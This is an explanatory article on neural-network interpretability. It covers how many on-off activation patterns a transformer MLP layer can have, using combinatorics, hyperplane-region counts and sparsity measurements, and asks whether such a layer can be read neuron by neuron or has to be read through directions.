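# Why a layer of thousands of neurons has combinatorially many activation patterns, and whether it can be read neuron by neuron

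## What are a neuron, an activation pattern and a direction?

An artificial neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as a photograph or a passage of text, into an output by passing lists of numbers through a series of layers. Each layer consists of simple units called neurons, each of which outputs a single number. The rules for turning inputs into outputs are contained in the network's weights, millions or billions of numbers that a training procedure gradually adjusts until the outputs are right. Because no programmer writes these rules, a network can work very well without its builders knowing how. Interpretability researchers try to find out, and they first have to decide whether to study neurons one by one or in combination.

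Nearly all of today's language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and carries one list of numbers per token through a stack of layers. In each layer, an attention block moves information between tokens, and then an MLP (multilayer perceptron) block works on each token separately. The neurons are in the MLP block.

### One MLP block, step by step

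The block starts from the token's current list of numbers, its input vector. In Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight model from Meta, that list has 4,096 entries. In the classic design, every neuron has its own list of 4,096 weights, one for each entry. The neuron multiplies each entry by the matching weight and adds up the products, often along with a constant. The result is one number, which can be positive or negative.

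The block then applies a fixed function, called the nonlinearity, to each neuron's sum separately. The classic choice is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Without the nonlinearity, the block's two rounds of weighted sums could be replaced by a single round. The function's output is the neuron's activation, and the activations of all the neurons for one token make up the layer's activation vector.

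The block then turns these activations back into a list of 4,096 numbers. Each neuron has a second list of weights, its output weights. The block multiplies each neuron's output weights by its activation and adds up the resulting lists. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) calls the numbers before this step "MLP activations" and the 4,096 numbers after it "MLP outputs". Only the MLP activations are neurons in the sense used here.

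### Neurons and the residual stream

The list that runs from layer to layer is called the residual stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) describe it as a running sum in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. It begins as the list that the model stores for the token, and each block then adds its output. The stream does no processing itself. Blocks take weighted sums of it and add weighted sums to it, and nothing else happens to it except a rescaling step that makes little difference to the argument.

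One could therefore rotate the whole stream, which means describing the same vectors along a new set of axes. If one also rotated the weights that read from it or write to it to match, the model would behave exactly as before. So nothing in the architecture makes the 17th number in the stream better to examine than some mixture of the 17th, the 400th and the 3,000th.

The neurons are different because the nonlinearity is applied to each one separately. If two neurons have weighted sums of 1 and −1, ReLU turns these into 1 and 0. Along axes turned by 45 degrees, the same two sums become about 1.41 and 0. ReLU leaves both unchanged, and turning the axes back gives 1 and −1. The result therefore depends on which axes ReLU is applied along. Researchers call the neurons a privileged basis, meaning a set of axes that the architecture makes different from others.

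The nonlinearity favours aligning meaningful properties with single neurons during training, but does not guarantee it. Olah (2022), in *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, compares this to computer memory, where processors operate on bytes, which encourages programs to keep each piece of information in a byte instead of scattering it over stray bits. Properties often do align with single neurons, but many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things.

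Papers do not always distinguish the two kinds of number. *Linguistic Minimal Pairs Elicit Linguistic Similarity in Large Language Models* (2024) lists Llama 3.1 8B with "4096 neurons per layer", but 4096 is the width of its residual stream. Arora and colleagues point out that earlier work used MLP outputs as the baseline when comparing a model's own units with learned alternatives. MLP outputs have the same width as the residual stream and no privileged basis, so a poor result for them is little evidence about neurons themselves.

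The true number of neurons is larger. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's technical paper, lists 32 layers for the 8B model, each with 14,336 neurons, or 3.5 times the width of the stream. Elhage and colleagues gave four times as the typical ratio in 2021, but it still varies between models. *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* (2026) surveys open models and reports a ratio of exactly 4 for SmolLM2-1.7B and about 2.7 for OLMo-2-7B.

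In some of the largest recent models, a layer contains many small MLPs, called experts, and only some of them run for each token. This design is called a "mixture of experts". According to Moonshot's model card for *Kimi K3*, an open-weight model from July 2026, nearly every layer has 896 experts, of which a router picks 16 for each token, plus two shared experts that always run. With 3,072 neurons per expert, such a layer has about 2.76 million neurons, and the model computes 55,296 of them for any given token.

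| Model | Layers | Width of the residual stream | Neurons per layer | Neurons in all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32 | 4,096 | 14,336 | 458,752 |
| Llama 3 405B | 126 | 16,384 | 53,248 | 6,709,248 |
| Kimi K3 | 93 (92 with experts) | 7,168 | 2,758,656 in each expert layer | about 254 million |

Kimi K3 also departs from the plain running sum by connecting the residuals across layers with weights that depend on an attention score (Raschka, 2026, *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*). Its successor, K3.1 Pro (weights released in November 2026), keeps the 93 layers and mainly changes the attention blocks.

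### Patterns and directions in a layer of three neurons

A layer with three neurons can illustrate the other terms. Suppose it takes three input numbers and uses ReLU. Neuron A has the weights (1, 1, 0), neuron B has (1, −3, 1) and neuron C has (−1, 3, 0). For the input (2, 1, 0), the weighted sums are 3, −1 and 1. ReLU sets the negative sum to zero, so the activation vector is (3, 0, 1).

The layer's activation pattern records only which neurons are on. In this example, the pattern is on, off, on. A neuron at 0.01 counts as on, just like one at 50.

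A direction is a fixed weighted combination of neurons, for instance 0.6 times A plus 0.8 times C, or (0.6, 0, 0.8) for short. To read it, one multiplies each activation by its weight in the direction and adds up the products: 0.6 × 3 + 0 × 0 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.6. Mathematicians call this the projection of the activation vector onto the direction. (By convention the squares of the weights add up to 1, as they do here, so that the result doesn't depend on how long someone happened to draw the arrow.)

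| Input | Activation vector | Activation pattern | Projection onto (0.6, 0, 0.8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1, 0) | (3, 0, 1) | on, off, on | 2.6 |
| (1, 2, 0) | (3, 0, 5) | on, off, on | 5.8 |
| (2, 1, 6) | (3, 5, 1) | on, on, on | 2.6 |

The first two inputs have the same pattern but different projections, while the first and third have the same projection but different patterns. The pattern and the projection each summarize the activation vector but discard different information, so a fact about the number of patterns does not automatically apply to directions.

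A single neuron is also a direction. Bau (2024), in *Geometry of Distributed Representations*, writes it as a vector with a 1 in the neuron's position and 0 everywhere else. For example, projecting onto (0, 1, 0) gives the activation of neuron B, the second of three neurons. Reading a layer neuron by neuron therefore means using only these directions, one per neuron, out of infinitely many.

A direction is worth reading if a feature lies along it. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as "this text is in French". In the most convenient case, every feature would have its own neuron. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) imagine an ideal image classifier where one neuron fires only for red and another only for a left-facing curve.

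The definition of a feature is less settled than this suggests. Olah considers several. Defining a feature as a property that people can articulate leaves out anything the network represents that people have no concept for. If any function of the input counts, then "car or cat" is as good a feature as "car", which seems wrong. He prefers to define features as the independent units that a representation decomposes into, or perhaps as whatever would ideally have its own neuron in a network with enough neurons. He admits that the first of these two definitions is fuzzy. The second makes one neuron per feature the ideal by definition.

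### When is a neuron on?

A ReLU neuron's output is either positive or exactly zero, so there is little question about whether the neuron is active. That question does arise for the gated neurons used in Llama and Kimi models.

A gated neuron has two lists of input weights and so computes two weighted sums, a gate value *g* and a second value *u*. In Llama 3 the activation is *g* × σ(*g*) × *u*, where σ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. If *g* is 6 and *u* is 2, the activation is about 12. If *g* is −6 and *u* is 2, it is about −0.03. The gate is closed for all practical purposes, yet the output is not zero. The Kimi K3 version, which *GC-MoE K3* (2026) spells out, is

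4 tanh(*g*/4) × σ(*g*) × 25 tanh(*u*/25).

Because tanh levels off at 1 and −1, this formula limits extreme values. It too gives exactly zero only when *g* or *u* is exactly zero, which almost never happens.

So for such models "on" is a convention. A researcher can call a neuron on when its gate value is positive, or when the size of its activation passes some threshold, and the two rules will produce different patterns from the same activations. Any claim about what share of neurons is active therefore depends on the rule. Activations can also be negative, because *u* can be negative while the gate value is large and positive. A neuron at −12 is still on, since it affects the layer's output as strongly as it would at 12, but in the opposite direction.

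In Kimi K3, the router turns whole experts on or off for each token. The neurons in the experts it skips, about 98 percent of the layer, compute nothing for that token.

### Local and distributed representation

The debate about single neurons predates language models. In *Distributed Representations*, Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart (1986) described the two options in terms researchers still use. In a local representation, each thing the network represents has its own unit. In a distributed representation, a pattern of activity over many units represents each thing, and each unit helps represent many things. They granted that local representations are easier to understand, because the structure of the network mirrors the structure of the knowledge in it, but argued for distributed representations on grounds of efficiency.

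One of their examples uses on-off units to encode the position of a dot on a plane. The local method divides the plane into small zones and gives each zone a unit, so accuracy grows only with the square root of the number of units. Coarse coding instead uses large overlapping zones, and a dot turns on every unit whose zone covers it. The combination of active units gives the dot's position precisely, even though each unit alone gives it only roughly. Accuracy grows in proportion to the number of units, and it improves as the zones get larger. The method works only if few dots are present at once, because when dots are crowded together, different combinations of them can produce the same pattern.

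Hinton and colleagues also trained a small network to produce the meanings of 20 words through 20 intermediate units, each of which helped represent many words. The network reached 99.9 percent accuracy. Removing one intermediate unit typically raised the error rate slightly for several words, whereas a local code would have lost one word. In 10,000 tests with a unit missing, the network made 140 errors, 83 of which were the exact meaning of another word. Because each unit affected several words, it would have been hard to tell what one was for by studying it alone.

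Neuroscientists' nickname for the local extreme is the "grandmother cell", a brain cell that responds to one's grandmother and to nothing else. Jerry Lettvin introduced it around 1969 in a course at MIT, with a made-up story about a neurosurgeon who cures a patient's obsession with his mother by removing all the cells that respond to her. For decades, people used the idea mostly as a straw man. In 2005, Itzhak Fried, Rodrigo Quian Quiroga and their colleagues found cells in epilepsy patients that responded to particular celebrities, including Jennifer Aniston. They interpreted the result as evidence for a sparse code, in which only a few of many neurons are active at a time. They did not conclude that grandmother cells exist, because they had not shown that only one cell responded to each person, or that the cell would ignore everyone they had not tested.

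Olah argues that a distributed representation can still be readable one neuron at a time. His example is the word embedding, a list of numbers that stands for a word. An embedding might have one direction for singular versus plural, another for male versus female and another for small versus large. The representation is distributed because the word is spread over all of these directions. But each direction has a plain meaning, and one could rotate the embedding so that each direction becomes a single coordinate.

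*Distributed Representations* (Olah, 2023) illustrates the point with an example from the neuroscientist Simon Thorpe, which has four colours and four shapes. A local code needs 16 neurons, one for each combination of colour and shape. A compositional code needs eight, one for each colour and one for each shape, so a green square turns on two of them. A dense code needs only four, because four on-off neurons have 16 patterns, one for each combination.

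The compositional code fits the 1986 definition of a distributed representation, because several neurons represent each object and each neuron helps represent many objects. It can also be read neuron by neuron, since one neuron means green and another means square. The dense code cannot be read this way, because none of its four neurons means much on its own. Olah treats the dense code as the extreme case of superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has neurons by having features share neurons. People have called both codes distributed, which is one reason the label is little help in determining whether a code can be read neuron by neuron.

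The compositional code also shows how a layer can have a great many patterns and still consist of parts that make sense separately. Olah thinks interpretability needs such parts because the space of activation vectors is far too large to explore point by point, so researchers must break the vectors into pieces they can understand independently. Arora and colleagues report that most of the field believes neurons, the obvious candidates, are unsuitable as these pieces, but they dispute that belief.

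The usual reason for that belief is that one feature may be spread over many neurons, and one neuron may respond to several unrelated features. Another, simpler argument relies only on the number of patterns. A layer with thousands of neurons has more possible on-off patterns than anyone could ever list. According to this argument, reading neurons one at a time therefore cannot scale, and researchers must read the layer through directions instead.

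## How many on-off patterns can a layer of thousands of neurons have?

The "number of patterns" can mean several quantities that differ enormously, so anyone who argues from it has to say which one they are using. The table gives four of them for one layer of Llama 3.1 8B, which has 14,336 neurons and 4,096 inputs.

| Patterns | Formula | For n = 14,336 |
|---|---|---|
| All on-off combinations | 2^n | about 10^4315 |
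| Combinations with exactly 100 neurons on | C(n, 100) | about 10^257 |
| Combinations that some input vector can produce (d = 4,096 inputs) | C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, d) | at most about 10^3725 |
| Combinations that occur during a training run | at most one per token | about 10^13 |

Here 10^4315 means a 1 followed by 4,315 zeros, and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k neurons out of n.

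### All combinations

One neuron has two states, on and off. Each additional neuron doubles the number of patterns, because it can be on or off with each existing pattern. Ten neurons therefore have 1,024 patterns, and twenty have about a million. In general, n neurons have 2^n patterns, so 14,336 neurons have 2^14,336, or about 3.7 × 10^4315.

Writing down any single pattern takes one bit per neuron, or 1,792 bytes, about as much as a page of text.

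On and off is also a coarse description. If we distinguish L levels of activation, a layer of n neurons has L^n states. For gated neurons, three levels are a natural choice (clearly negative, near zero, clearly positive), which gives 3^14,336, or about 10^6840, states. Computers often store an activation in 16 bits, which have 65,536 possible values, so the layer can have at most about 10^69,049 different activation vectors in that format.

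Nearly all of the 2^14,336 on-off patterns have about half their neurons on, for the same reason that a long series of coin tosses comes out about half heads. All but about two in a billion have between 6,809 and 7,527 neurons on. A network with freshly randomized weights produces patterns of this kind because its weighted sums are positive about as often as negative, but trained networks with ReLU neurons mostly don't.

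### Patterns with few neurons on

To count the patterns with exactly k neurons on, pick the neurons one after another. There are n choices for the first, n − 1 for the second and so on, and one then divides by the number of orders in which the same k neurons could have come up. The result is

C(n, k) = n! / (k! (n − k)!).

A layer of 14,336 neurons has 102,753,280 patterns with exactly two neurons on, about 1.8 × 10^15 with four on, and about 3.3 × 10^257 with 100 on. Including the patterns with fewer than 100 on adds less than one percent to the last figure, because each additional neuron, up to 100, multiplies the number of patterns by more than 140.

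In *The Lazy Neuron Phenomenon*, Li, You and colleagues (2022) measured how many neurons are on in T5-Base, a Google language model with ReLU neurons. About half were on at the start of training. By the end the average was 2.7 percent, with individual layers between 1.1 and 12 percent. Nothing in the training objective rewarded this sparsity. It also appeared in image models trained on random labels or random images, so Li and colleagues speculate that the dynamics of training cause it.

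Most large language models later moved away from ReLU, but some have returned to a variant that squares ReLU's output. This variant still gives exact zeros, so they can be counted. Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2026) found in *BitSparse* that 92.73 percent of the activations in NVIDIA's Nemotron-H-8B were exactly zero. The share varied little between batches of text, and the lowest of 256 batches was 91.76 percent. In a small model they trained themselves, the share of zeros rose from about 50 percent to 82 percent.

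A small penalty during training can make activations far sparser. In *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models*, Cetin, Peluchetti and colleagues (2026) trained gated models with ReLU on the gate. Their model with 1.5 billion parameters had 911 of 5,632 neurons on for an average token. When they added a small penalty on the total size of the activations, the average fell below 30, with practically no loss on seven standard tests. Larger models had fewer active neurons per layer, with 39 in a model of half a billion parameters and 24 in one of two billion.

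Llama 3.1 is harder to measure because its neurons are almost never at exactly zero. Szatkowski, Będkowski and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models*, instead measured how many activations can be set to zero before the model gets noticeably worse. For each token, they kept the largest activations, up to a fixed share of the total, and zeroed the rest. Llama 3.1 8B kept at least 99 percent of its average test performance with 51.89 percent of its activations removed, and the instruction-tuned version did so with 61.96 percent removed. Bigger models kept that performance with more removed, up to 84.05 percent in the instruction-tuned Gemma 3 27B. Szatkowski and colleagues regard these figures as lower bounds because a method fitted to each layer might remove more.

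The following table turns these averages into numbers of patterns. For Llama, it counts as "on" the activations that remain after the removal.

| Model | Neurons per layer | On for an average token | Patterns with that many on |
|---|---|---|---|
| T5-Base | 3,072 | about 83 | 10^164 |
| Nemotron-H-8B | 21,504 | about 1,563 | 10^2431 |
| Gated ReLU model, 1.5 billion parameters | 5,632 | 911 | 10^1080 |
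| The same with a mild penalty | 5,632 | fewer than 30 | at most 10^80 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14,336 | about 6,897 | 10^4309 |

Sparsity of this degree barely changes the count for Llama, because close to half the neurons are still on. In the most extreme case, sparsity reduces the count by more than a thousand orders of magnitude, but there are still far too many patterns to list.

These counts assume that any set of neurons could be active. If the same 83 neurons were on for every token and the rest were dead, T5-Base would have a single pattern per layer. Li and colleagues found no dead neurons in the first layer over 409,600 tokens, and about 93.5 percent of the neurons were on for less than a tenth of the tokens. So the active set changes from token to token.

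The number of neurons that are on also varies from token to token. In the models that Cetin and colleagues trained with a penalty, the token with the most neurons on in a layer often had more than ten times the average number. Fragments of web addresses and the beginnings of contractions ("doesn", "couldn") had the fewest. Words that carry more information, such as "Vermont" and "formaldehyde", had the most, as did the first few tokens of a text, where the model has little context.

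Neurons do not switch on independently of one another either, which reduces the variety further. Zhu and colleagues give a formula for this that is also useful for the geometry below. If each of n neurons is on with probability p, independently of the others, then recording which ones are on takes about n × H(p) bits on average, where

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

This quantity, the entropy, is 1 bit per neuron when p is one half. For Nemotron-H, where p is 0.0727, it is about 0.376 bits per neuron, or about 8,080 bits for the layer, compared with 21,504 if p were one half. Correlations between neurons can only lower the layer's total, and none of these measurements shows by how much in a real model.

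In a mixture of experts, the router's choice also increases the number of possible patterns. Kimi K3's router can choose 16 of 896 experts in about 7 × 10^33 ways, not counting the on-off patterns of the neurons inside them.

### Patterns that an input can produce

The neurons of a layer all receive the same input, so some on-off combinations may be impossible. For example, suppose three neurons receive two numbers, x and y. Neuron A is on when x is above 0, neuron B when y is above 0, and neuron C when x + y is above 1. There are eight combinations, but A off, B off and C on cannot happen, because two numbers that are zero or less never add up to more than 1. Each of the other seven occurs for some input.

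Each neuron corresponds to a line across the plane of inputs and is on for inputs on one side of it. The first line divides the plane into two regions. The second crosses the first, making four. The third crosses the other two at different points, which divide it into three pieces. Each piece cuts an existing region in two, bringing the total to seven. An eighth region would require the third line to pass through all four existing regions, which a straight line cannot do.

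With three inputs, each neuron's boundary is a plane, and with d inputs it is a hyperplane, a flat surface with one dimension fewer than the space. The set of inputs that share a pattern is called an activation region. The number of patterns a layer of n neurons can produce is therefore the number of regions into which n hyperplanes divide a d-dimensional space.

The argument with the third line works in any number of dimensions. A new hyperplane is itself a space of d − 1 dimensions, and the n − 1 older hyperplanes cut it into pieces. Each piece splits one old region in two. Writing R(n, d) for the number of regions, this gives

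R(n, d) = R(n − 1, d) + R(n − 1, d − 1).

*A Framework for the construction of upper bounds* (2018) uses this step in a proof by induction, and *Compelling ReLU Networks to Exhibit Exponentially Many Linear Regions at Initialization* (2023) points out how closely it resembles Pascal's triangle, where each entry is the sum of two entries in the row above. The solution is a sum of such entries:

R(n, d) = C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, d).

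For three lines in a plane, this is 1 + 3 + 3 = 7. The result goes back to Thomas Zaslavsky in 1975. As *Bounding and Counting Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks* (2017) explains, the sum is the maximum number of regions, which hyperplanes reach when they are in general position. Roughly, this means that shifting them slightly would not change the number of regions. In the plane, for example, no two lines are parallel and no three meet at one point. Randomly chosen weights satisfy this condition.

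If a layer has at least as many inputs as neurons, the sum includes every possible k and equals 2^n, so every pattern is possible. For example, the earlier layer with three neurons and three inputs can produce all eight patterns. A transformer's MLP block doesn't meet this condition because it has several times as many neurons as inputs.

For n = 14,336 and d = 4,096, the sum has 4,097 terms, and entropy gives a convenient upper limit on it. The sum equals the number of patterns with at most d neurons on. (The two sets of patterns have the same size but need not be the same.) Suppose each neuron is switched on at random with probability d/n = 2/7. Each pattern with at most d neurons on then has a probability of at least 2^(−n × H(d/n)). Probabilities cannot add up to more than 1, so there are at most 2^(n × H(d/n)) such patterns. H(2/7) is about 0.863, so this limit is about 2^12,374.

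The layer can thus produce at most about 2^12,374 patterns, or 10^3725. That is fewer than one in 10^590 of all conceivable combinations, but it is still too many to list: the limit has more than 3,700 digits, compared with 4,316 for the number of all combinations.

Two details of real models change the calculation. The first is that the gated MLP, in the form that Szatkowski and colleagues give for modern models, has no added constants, or biases. Every gate's boundary then passes through the point where all inputs are zero. Three lines through one point make only six regions. *Overparameterized ReLU Neural Networks Learn the Simplest Models* (2022) gives the general limit for this case, which is

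2 × [C(n − 1, 0) + C(n − 1, 1) + … + C(n − 1, d − 1)].

Without biases, the count for Llama's layer is roughly 57 percent of the count with them, a negligible loss on this scale. Multiplying an input vector by a positive number also leaves the pattern unchanged when there are no biases, so the vector's length does not matter.

The count also depends on the rule for calling a gated neuron on. If a neuron is on when its gate value is positive, each neuron has one hyperplane and the calculation holds. *Blessing of Multilinguality* (2025) uses another common rule, which counts a neuron in a Llama model as on when its activation is positive. The activation is positive when the gate value and the second value have the same sign, so each neuron has two hyperplanes and is on in two opposite regions of the four they form. The same entropy limit for 28,672 hyperplanes is roughly 2^17,000, which is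 more than the 2^14,336 possible patterns, so it no longer excludes any. A threshold on the size of the activation gives curved boundaries, to which the formula does not apply.

The formula also treats every list of 4,096 numbers as a possible input, but in a working model the list comes from a text. The number of possible texts hardly limits the number of patterns. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* gives a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, so there are more than 10^3725 different sequences of 730 tokens. But most of these sequences are gibberish, and nobody knows how many of the possible patterns sensible text could produce.

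### Hanin and Rolnick's result on deep networks

Much of the research on activation regions covers whole networks rather than single layers. In a deep network, the boundary of a neuron in a later layer can bend wherever it meets the boundary of an earlier neuron, and a bent boundary can cut more regions than a flat one. Researchers in the 2010s used this to explain why depth helps. According to their bounds, which *On the Number of Linear Regions of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020) summarizes, the maximum number of regions grows exponentially with depth.

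Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns*, asked how many regions a typical network has. They proved a limit on the average number for networks with random weights and biases, provided that the neurons' outputs do not change too steeply with the input and that the biases are not too concentrated around particular values. Per unit of volume in the input space, the average is at most

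(T × N)^d / d!

where N is the number of neurons in the whole network, d is the number of inputs, and T is a constant that depends on those two conditions. (This holds when N is at least d. Otherwise the limit is 2^N.) The depth of the network does not appear in the formula. For the entire input space they argued, without a full proof, that the average should be about N^d / d!, as in a network with a single layer.

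The idea behind the proof is easiest to see along a straight line through the input space, where a new region begins wherever a neuron switches on or off. For the line to cross exponentially many regions, a typical neuron would have to switch many times, so its weighted sum would have to repeatedly cross the threshold set by its bias, which rarely happens with random weights. If each neuron switches about once, the line crosses about as many regions as there are neurons.

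Hanin and Rolnick tested the prediction on small networks trained to recognize handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. They could not count regions in the full space of images, so they counted them on flat two-dimensional slices, each passing through the origin and two training images. They added the neurons one at a time and recorded which regions each one cut. On a slice, d is 2, so the prediction is about half the square of the number of neurons, or 1,800 for a network with three layers of 20 neurons each. The counts started near the predicted values, dipped slightly during training and then recovered, and they never grew exponentially.

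Digit recognition might be too easy to require many regions, so Hanin and Rolnick also trained networks to memorize random labels, a task where extra regions should help. One network had three layers of 32 neurons and memorized labels for random points in a plane. The predicted number of regions was 96²/2 = 4,608. Memorizing more points raised the count, but only by a small factor, and training failed when the task became too hard. By the bounds in the 2020 summary, the most regions that any choice of weights could give a network of this shape is between 135,424 and about 148 million, and training produced far fewer than even the lower figure.

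The "surprisingly few" in the title is relative to the maximum for deep networks and does not carry over to one wide layer. A single layer in general position has exactly the number of regions given by Zaslavsky's formula, whatever its weights, so its average equals its maximum. The experiments found small counts mainly because they counted regions in two-dimensional slices. With 14,336 neurons and 4,096 inputs, the formula N^d / d! gives about 2^13,305, which exceeds the limit of 2^12,374 because the formula is a good approximation only when neurons greatly outnumber inputs. The experiments also date from 2019 and used fully connected networks with at most a few hundred neurons, so they are weak evidence about how training affects the regions of a large language model.

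### Counting the regions of a given network

Zaslavsky's formula gives the number of regions for hyperplanes in general position, but a particular set of weights may not put them in general position. Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks*, proved that counting the regions exactly for arbitrary weights is #P-hard, even for networks with one hidden layer. #P-hard problems are at least as hard as counting the solutions to any problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly, and computer scientists widely believe that no fast method exists for them.

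A small example shows why counting the patterns is hard. Suppose three neurons compare three inputs. The first is on when x > y, the second when y > z, and the third when x > z. Three planes through the origin in general position would give eight patterns, but these neurons have only six, one for each way of ranking three different numbers. If x > y and y > z, for example, then x > z, so the third neuron must be on. With many inputs and an arbitrary selection of pairs to compare, counting the patterns means counting the consistent sets of comparison results, which earlier work had shown to be #P-hard. Stargalla and colleagues built their proof on that result.

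Such exact alignments between weights are unlikely to arise by chance, so the formula is probably a good guide for an ordinary trained layer. The problem is harder for networks with two or more hidden layers. Stargalla and colleagues showed that deciding whether such a network has more than one linear region is NP-hard, and that under common assumptions no fast method can estimate the number of regions to within an exponential factor.

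The term "linear region" also has several meanings. Within each activation region, a ReLU network computes a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant, and it sometimes computes the same function in neighbouring regions. Only some researchers merge such neighbours into one linear region. Stargalla and colleagues found six definitions in use and traced some minor errors in earlier papers to confusion between them. In one of their examples, a network with two inputs and six neurons has 7, 5, 4 or 3 regions, depending on the definition. Only the 7 is a count of on-off patterns, of which six neurons could have 64.

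### Patterns that occur in practice

A layer computes one activation vector for each token, so it can produce at most as many patterns as there are tokens. According to *A Survey on Large Language Models with some Insights on their Capabilities* (2025), Meta trained Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens. *Kimi K2* (2025) reports that Moonshot trained Kimi K2 on 15.5 trillion. In a training run of this size, a layer therefore produces at most about 1.5 × 10^13 patterns. This limit holds even though the weights change throughout training, which moves the hyperplanes.

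The number of different patterns could be lower, since a repeated passage can produce the same pattern again, but it is probably not much lower. Two patterns are different if even one of the 14,336 neurons differs, and with so many neurons, some are likely to be close enough to their thresholds that a small change in context flips them.

At 1,792 bytes each, the patterns that one layer of Llama 3.1 8B went through in training would fill at most about 27 petabytes, which a large data centre could hold. The conceivable patterns, the possible patterns and the patterns with 100 neurons on are all too numerous to store, and no training run could sample more than a tiny fraction of them. Even the patterns with just four neurons on outnumber the training tokens by more than a hundred to one. Using the model after training adds further patterns, but a thousand times as many tokens would only raise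 the maximum number of patterns produced from about 10^13 to about 10^16.

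## Does a huge number of patterns by itself rule out reading neurons one at a time?

A huge number of patterns does not by itself rule out reading neurons one at a time. Suppose a building has 64 doors, and its alarm system records which are open in a 64-bit memory word, with one bit per door. The word has 2^64 possible states, or about 1.8 × 10^19, and looking at them all would take 585 years at a billion states per second. Yet 64 labels ("bit 1 is the front door", "bit 2 is the loading bay" and so on) are enough to interpret every state, including those that have never occurred.

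The same 64 bits could instead hold eight encrypted letters. A label for bit 17 would then be useless, because in a good cipher each bit depends on all eight letters and on the key. The alarm word and the encrypted word both have 2^64 states, but only the alarm word can be read bit by bit using labels.

The alarm word works like the compositional code for colours and shapes, while the encrypted word is closer to the dense code. Olah compares these codes in a 2023 note and adds that networks have to trade one against the other. Ten on-off neurons can represent ten features that occur in any combination, in which case ten labels explain every pattern. They can instead represent 1,024 unrelated things that never occur together, but explaining those patterns takes 1,024 entries. Networks can also mix the two codes, and the number of patterns alone is not enough to tell which they use.

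The number of patterns does rule out a dictionary that gives each whole pattern its own meaning. *Clustering of Neural Activity*, a paper on the retina's output cells, makes this point for about 200 neurons, which have some 10^60 patterns. Most of these would never occur even in a life of 100 years, so the brain cannot attach a separate meaning to each and must group them. Labelling neurons one at a time is also a way of grouping patterns, since a label such as "front door open" covers half of the alarm word's states.

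### Olah's argument from computer memory

Olah's 2022 note on interpretable variables, which compared neurons to bytes, also gives the best-developed version of the argument from size. It starts from the curse of dimensionality, which is that the volume of a space grows exponentially with its number of dimensions. People usually treat this as a problem for learning, because a network seems to need an exponential amount of data to learn a function over such a space. Olah asks how a person could understand the function without an exponential amount of time.

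One could study toy networks with few inputs, or a large network's behaviour near one input at a time, but neither explains the large network as a whole. One could also consider only the inputs that occur in practice. Olah once favoured this approach, but he now thinks realistic inputs still vary in too many ways. For example, any object could enter a photograph from any side.

Programmers face the same problem when they reverse-engineer software that may accept astronomically many inputs. They often solve it by reading the code, which has a limited length. A network's weights are also a limited description, though a long one. *Representation Learning* (2012) uses the large number of patterns as an argument for distributed codes. Methods that give each region of the input space its own unit need about N parameters to distinguish N regions. Multi-layer networks can distinguish up to 2^N regions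 with about N parameters, because they reuse each parameter in many regions. This reuse makes so many patterns possible while keeping the description short.

*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) applies the same contrast to proofs that a model performs at or above a certain level. The simplest proof is to run the model on every possible input sequence, which requires no understanding of the model but takes too much computation for larger models or larger sets of inputs. Proofs that use knowledge of the model's mechanism are shorter.

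Reading the weights alone is not enough to understand a network. Olah compares a weight to the line of code "y = x + 5", which means nothing to a reader who does not know what x and y are. A weight describes how one activation affects another, so its meaning depends on theirs. To solve the same problem, reverse engineers divide a computer's memory into variables they can understand separately. Olah concludes that interpretability researchers must do the same with activations, except in special cases such as transformers without MLP blocks. He considers dividing up the activations more basic than dividing a network into modules. A program written as one giant function would be hard to understand, but he finds the idea of a program whose memory has no meaningful variables "terrifying".

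The variables could still be neurons. Olah's table of parallels between programs and networks lists "Neuron / Feature Direction" as the counterpart of a variable. The analogy also cannot show that networks have such variables. Programs have them because programmers find them convenient, whereas training adjusts a network's weights only to get the outputs right.

### Three codes with four patterns each

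Two neurons, A and B, are enough to show that codes with the same number of patterns can behave differently. Suppose a layer represents how friendly and how formal a text is, with negative scores for hostile and casual texts. Consider eight texts that score 3 or −3 on one feature and 1 or −1 on the other. A neuron counts as on when its activation is positive.

In the aligned code, A's activation is the friendliness score and B's is the formality score. The eight texts produce all four on-off patterns, and these two labels explain all four.

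The rotated code turns the axes by 45 degrees:

A = 0.71 × (friendliness − formality)

B = 0.71 × (friendliness + formality)

(The factor 0.71 is 1/√2, rounded.) The table shows four of the texts. The other four have the same numbers with all signs reversed.

| Friendliness | Formality | A, rotated | B, rotated | Projection onto (0.71, 0.71) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 1.41 | 2.83 | 3 |
| 1 | 3 | −1.41 | 2.83 | 1 |
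| −1 | 3 | −2.83 | 1.41 | −1 |
| −3 | 1 | −2.83 | −1.41 | −3 |

The eight texts again produce four patterns, but reading the neurons individually is now misleading. The sign of B matches the sign of friendliness for six of the eight texts and the sign of formality for six, so someone labelling B would conclude that it responds to two unrelated things. An activation of 1.41 in B can come from a slightly hostile, very formal text or from a very friendly, slightly casual one. Projecting onto (0.71, 0.71) recovers friendliness exactly, and projecting onto (−0.71, 0.71) recovers formality exactly.

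In this example, the on-off patterns are no better than the individual neurons for identifying friendly texts. A friendly text and a hostile one can both produce the pattern "A off, B on", so even a complete dictionary of patterns would not be enough to tell which texts are friendly. Olah notes that neurons that are only ever on or off cannot demonstrate a rotated code, so this example needs graded scores.

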